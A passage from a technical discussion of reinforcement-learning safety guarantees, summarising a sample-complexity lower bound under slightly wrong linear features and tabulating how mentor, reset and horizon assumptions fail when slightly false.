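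In tasks with many steps, a small error can be ruinous. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a learner that estimates values as a weighted sum of d features, with an error of at most δ for every policy. In their example, a run consists of H two-way choices and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. The number of runs needed is at least of order

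min( S, 2ᴴ, e^(dδ²/16) ).

With 50 choices, 56,000 features and an error of 0.1, this is about 10¹⁵ runs. The example works because, with so many features, every state can have a description almost unrelated to all the others. A weighted sum can then be nearly right everywhere without giving the learner any useful hint about where to search. If the error falls to 0.01 with the same number of features, the last term drops to about 1.4 and the bound no longer rules anything out. A nearly true assumption is therefore harmless if its error is below some threshold, but learning becomes infeasible above it, and a designer is unlikely to know which side a real system is on.

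Du and colleagues also show that a learner on its own may need exponentially many runs to find the best policy, even if that policy is exactly a linear rule in the features. A learner that watches a mentor follow the policy needs only a polynomial number. Both learners assume that the policy is in the class, so the mentor here does much more than move the requirement.

The table lists the main assumptions, with the effect of a small error in each.

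| Assumption | What it is about | Who could check it | If it is slightly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True world-model in the class | The whole environment | Nobody completely; designers can test for particular errors | One missing danger can remove all protection; planning may need exponentially more data |
| True partial hypothesis | The features it describes | People who know those features | The agent keeps only what its other true hypotheses guarantee |
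| True mentor-model | The mentor's response to each history | The mentor, by reviewing predictions | No proved limit for the conservative imitator; a square-root loss for the one that stops |
| Mentor's policy in a known class | The complexity of the mentor's rule | The mentor and the designers, in part | Each mistake does limited harm, but their number has no proved limit |
| Local generalization | Which old advice is safe to reuse | Experts in the field, for the pairs of situations they think of | Harm grows with the size of the violation; a sudden jump in danger can be fatal |
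| Exchangeability | How cases arrive | Whoever selects the cases | The error limit rises by at most the share of cases that differ |
| Resets | What carries over between episodes | Engineers who run the environment | Small leftovers, such as wear, can build up until something breaks |
| Bounded cost of error | Repairs and spare parts | The owner | The loss grows in proportion to the true cost of a mistake |
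| Short horizon | How far the task or the agent's goal extends | The designer, for the task; nobody fully, for a trained agent's aims | The guarantee leaves out any harm just beyond the horizon |
| Competent mentor on call | A person's knowledge and response time | The owner, by testing and timing the mentor | Wrong answers cause harm directly, and a late answer may be as bad as none |
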